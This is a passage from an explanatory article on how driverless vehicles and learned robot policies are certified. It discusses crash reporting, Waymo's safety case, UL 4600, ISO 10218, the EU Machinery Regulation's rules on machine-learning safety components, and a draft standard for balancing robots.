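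The district could report these cases because its buses carry cameras. Most near misses happen out of view of such cameras. An operator's own recordings may contain many more, but American rules require companies to report crashes, not every close call. The rules also don't require companies to publish their mileage. ConsumerAffairs notes that IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate for Waymo only because the company voluntarily discloses its miles.

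### What certifiers accept

Certifiers have to approve a robot before such a record exists. As of late 2026, none of the main published standards and laws for these robots requires a formal proof of the learned policy.

Developers of driverless vehicles usually make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. In its safety case, Waymo aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Its engineers group the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria for each group and test every new software version against them. Waymo treats the crash comparison as a later check on this process and does not use it to decide whether a version is safe enough to release.

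UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard that sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. It was first published in 2020 and is now in its third edition, from 2023. It calls for independent assessment and continued monitoring after release, but largely lets developers choose their methods. They may include a formal proof as evidence, or argue from simulation, road tests and a conventional backup system. The standard would have given Cruise's engineers a reason to consider what happens after a collision, but it could not have ensured that they thought of a person under the car.

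ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation around it. Its reliability requirements apply to the protective functions, so if these keep people safe whatever the policy commands, the manufacturer doesn't have to prove anything about the policy. This approach works best where a fence or a low force limit is enough to prevent injuries.

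The difficulty returns when a protective function uses machine learning, for example when a trained network detects people and stops the arm. The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and perform safety functions. If such systems are built into a machine, the body must assess only those systems, not the whole machine. The requirement does not cover a policy that only performs a task such as folding towels.

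It is unclear whether the wording covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory, since its behaviour no longer evolves. The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. This requirement applies to the whole sequence of actions. A formal proof would be one way to show that a machine meets it, but the regulation does not require one.

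Standards that treat stopping as the safe response don't suit walking robots well, because these robots can fall when they stop. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. It was still a working draft in 2025. Without a finished standard, the simplest way to protect people from a falling humanoid is to keep people out of its reach, which rules out much of the work companies hope to sell humanoids for.
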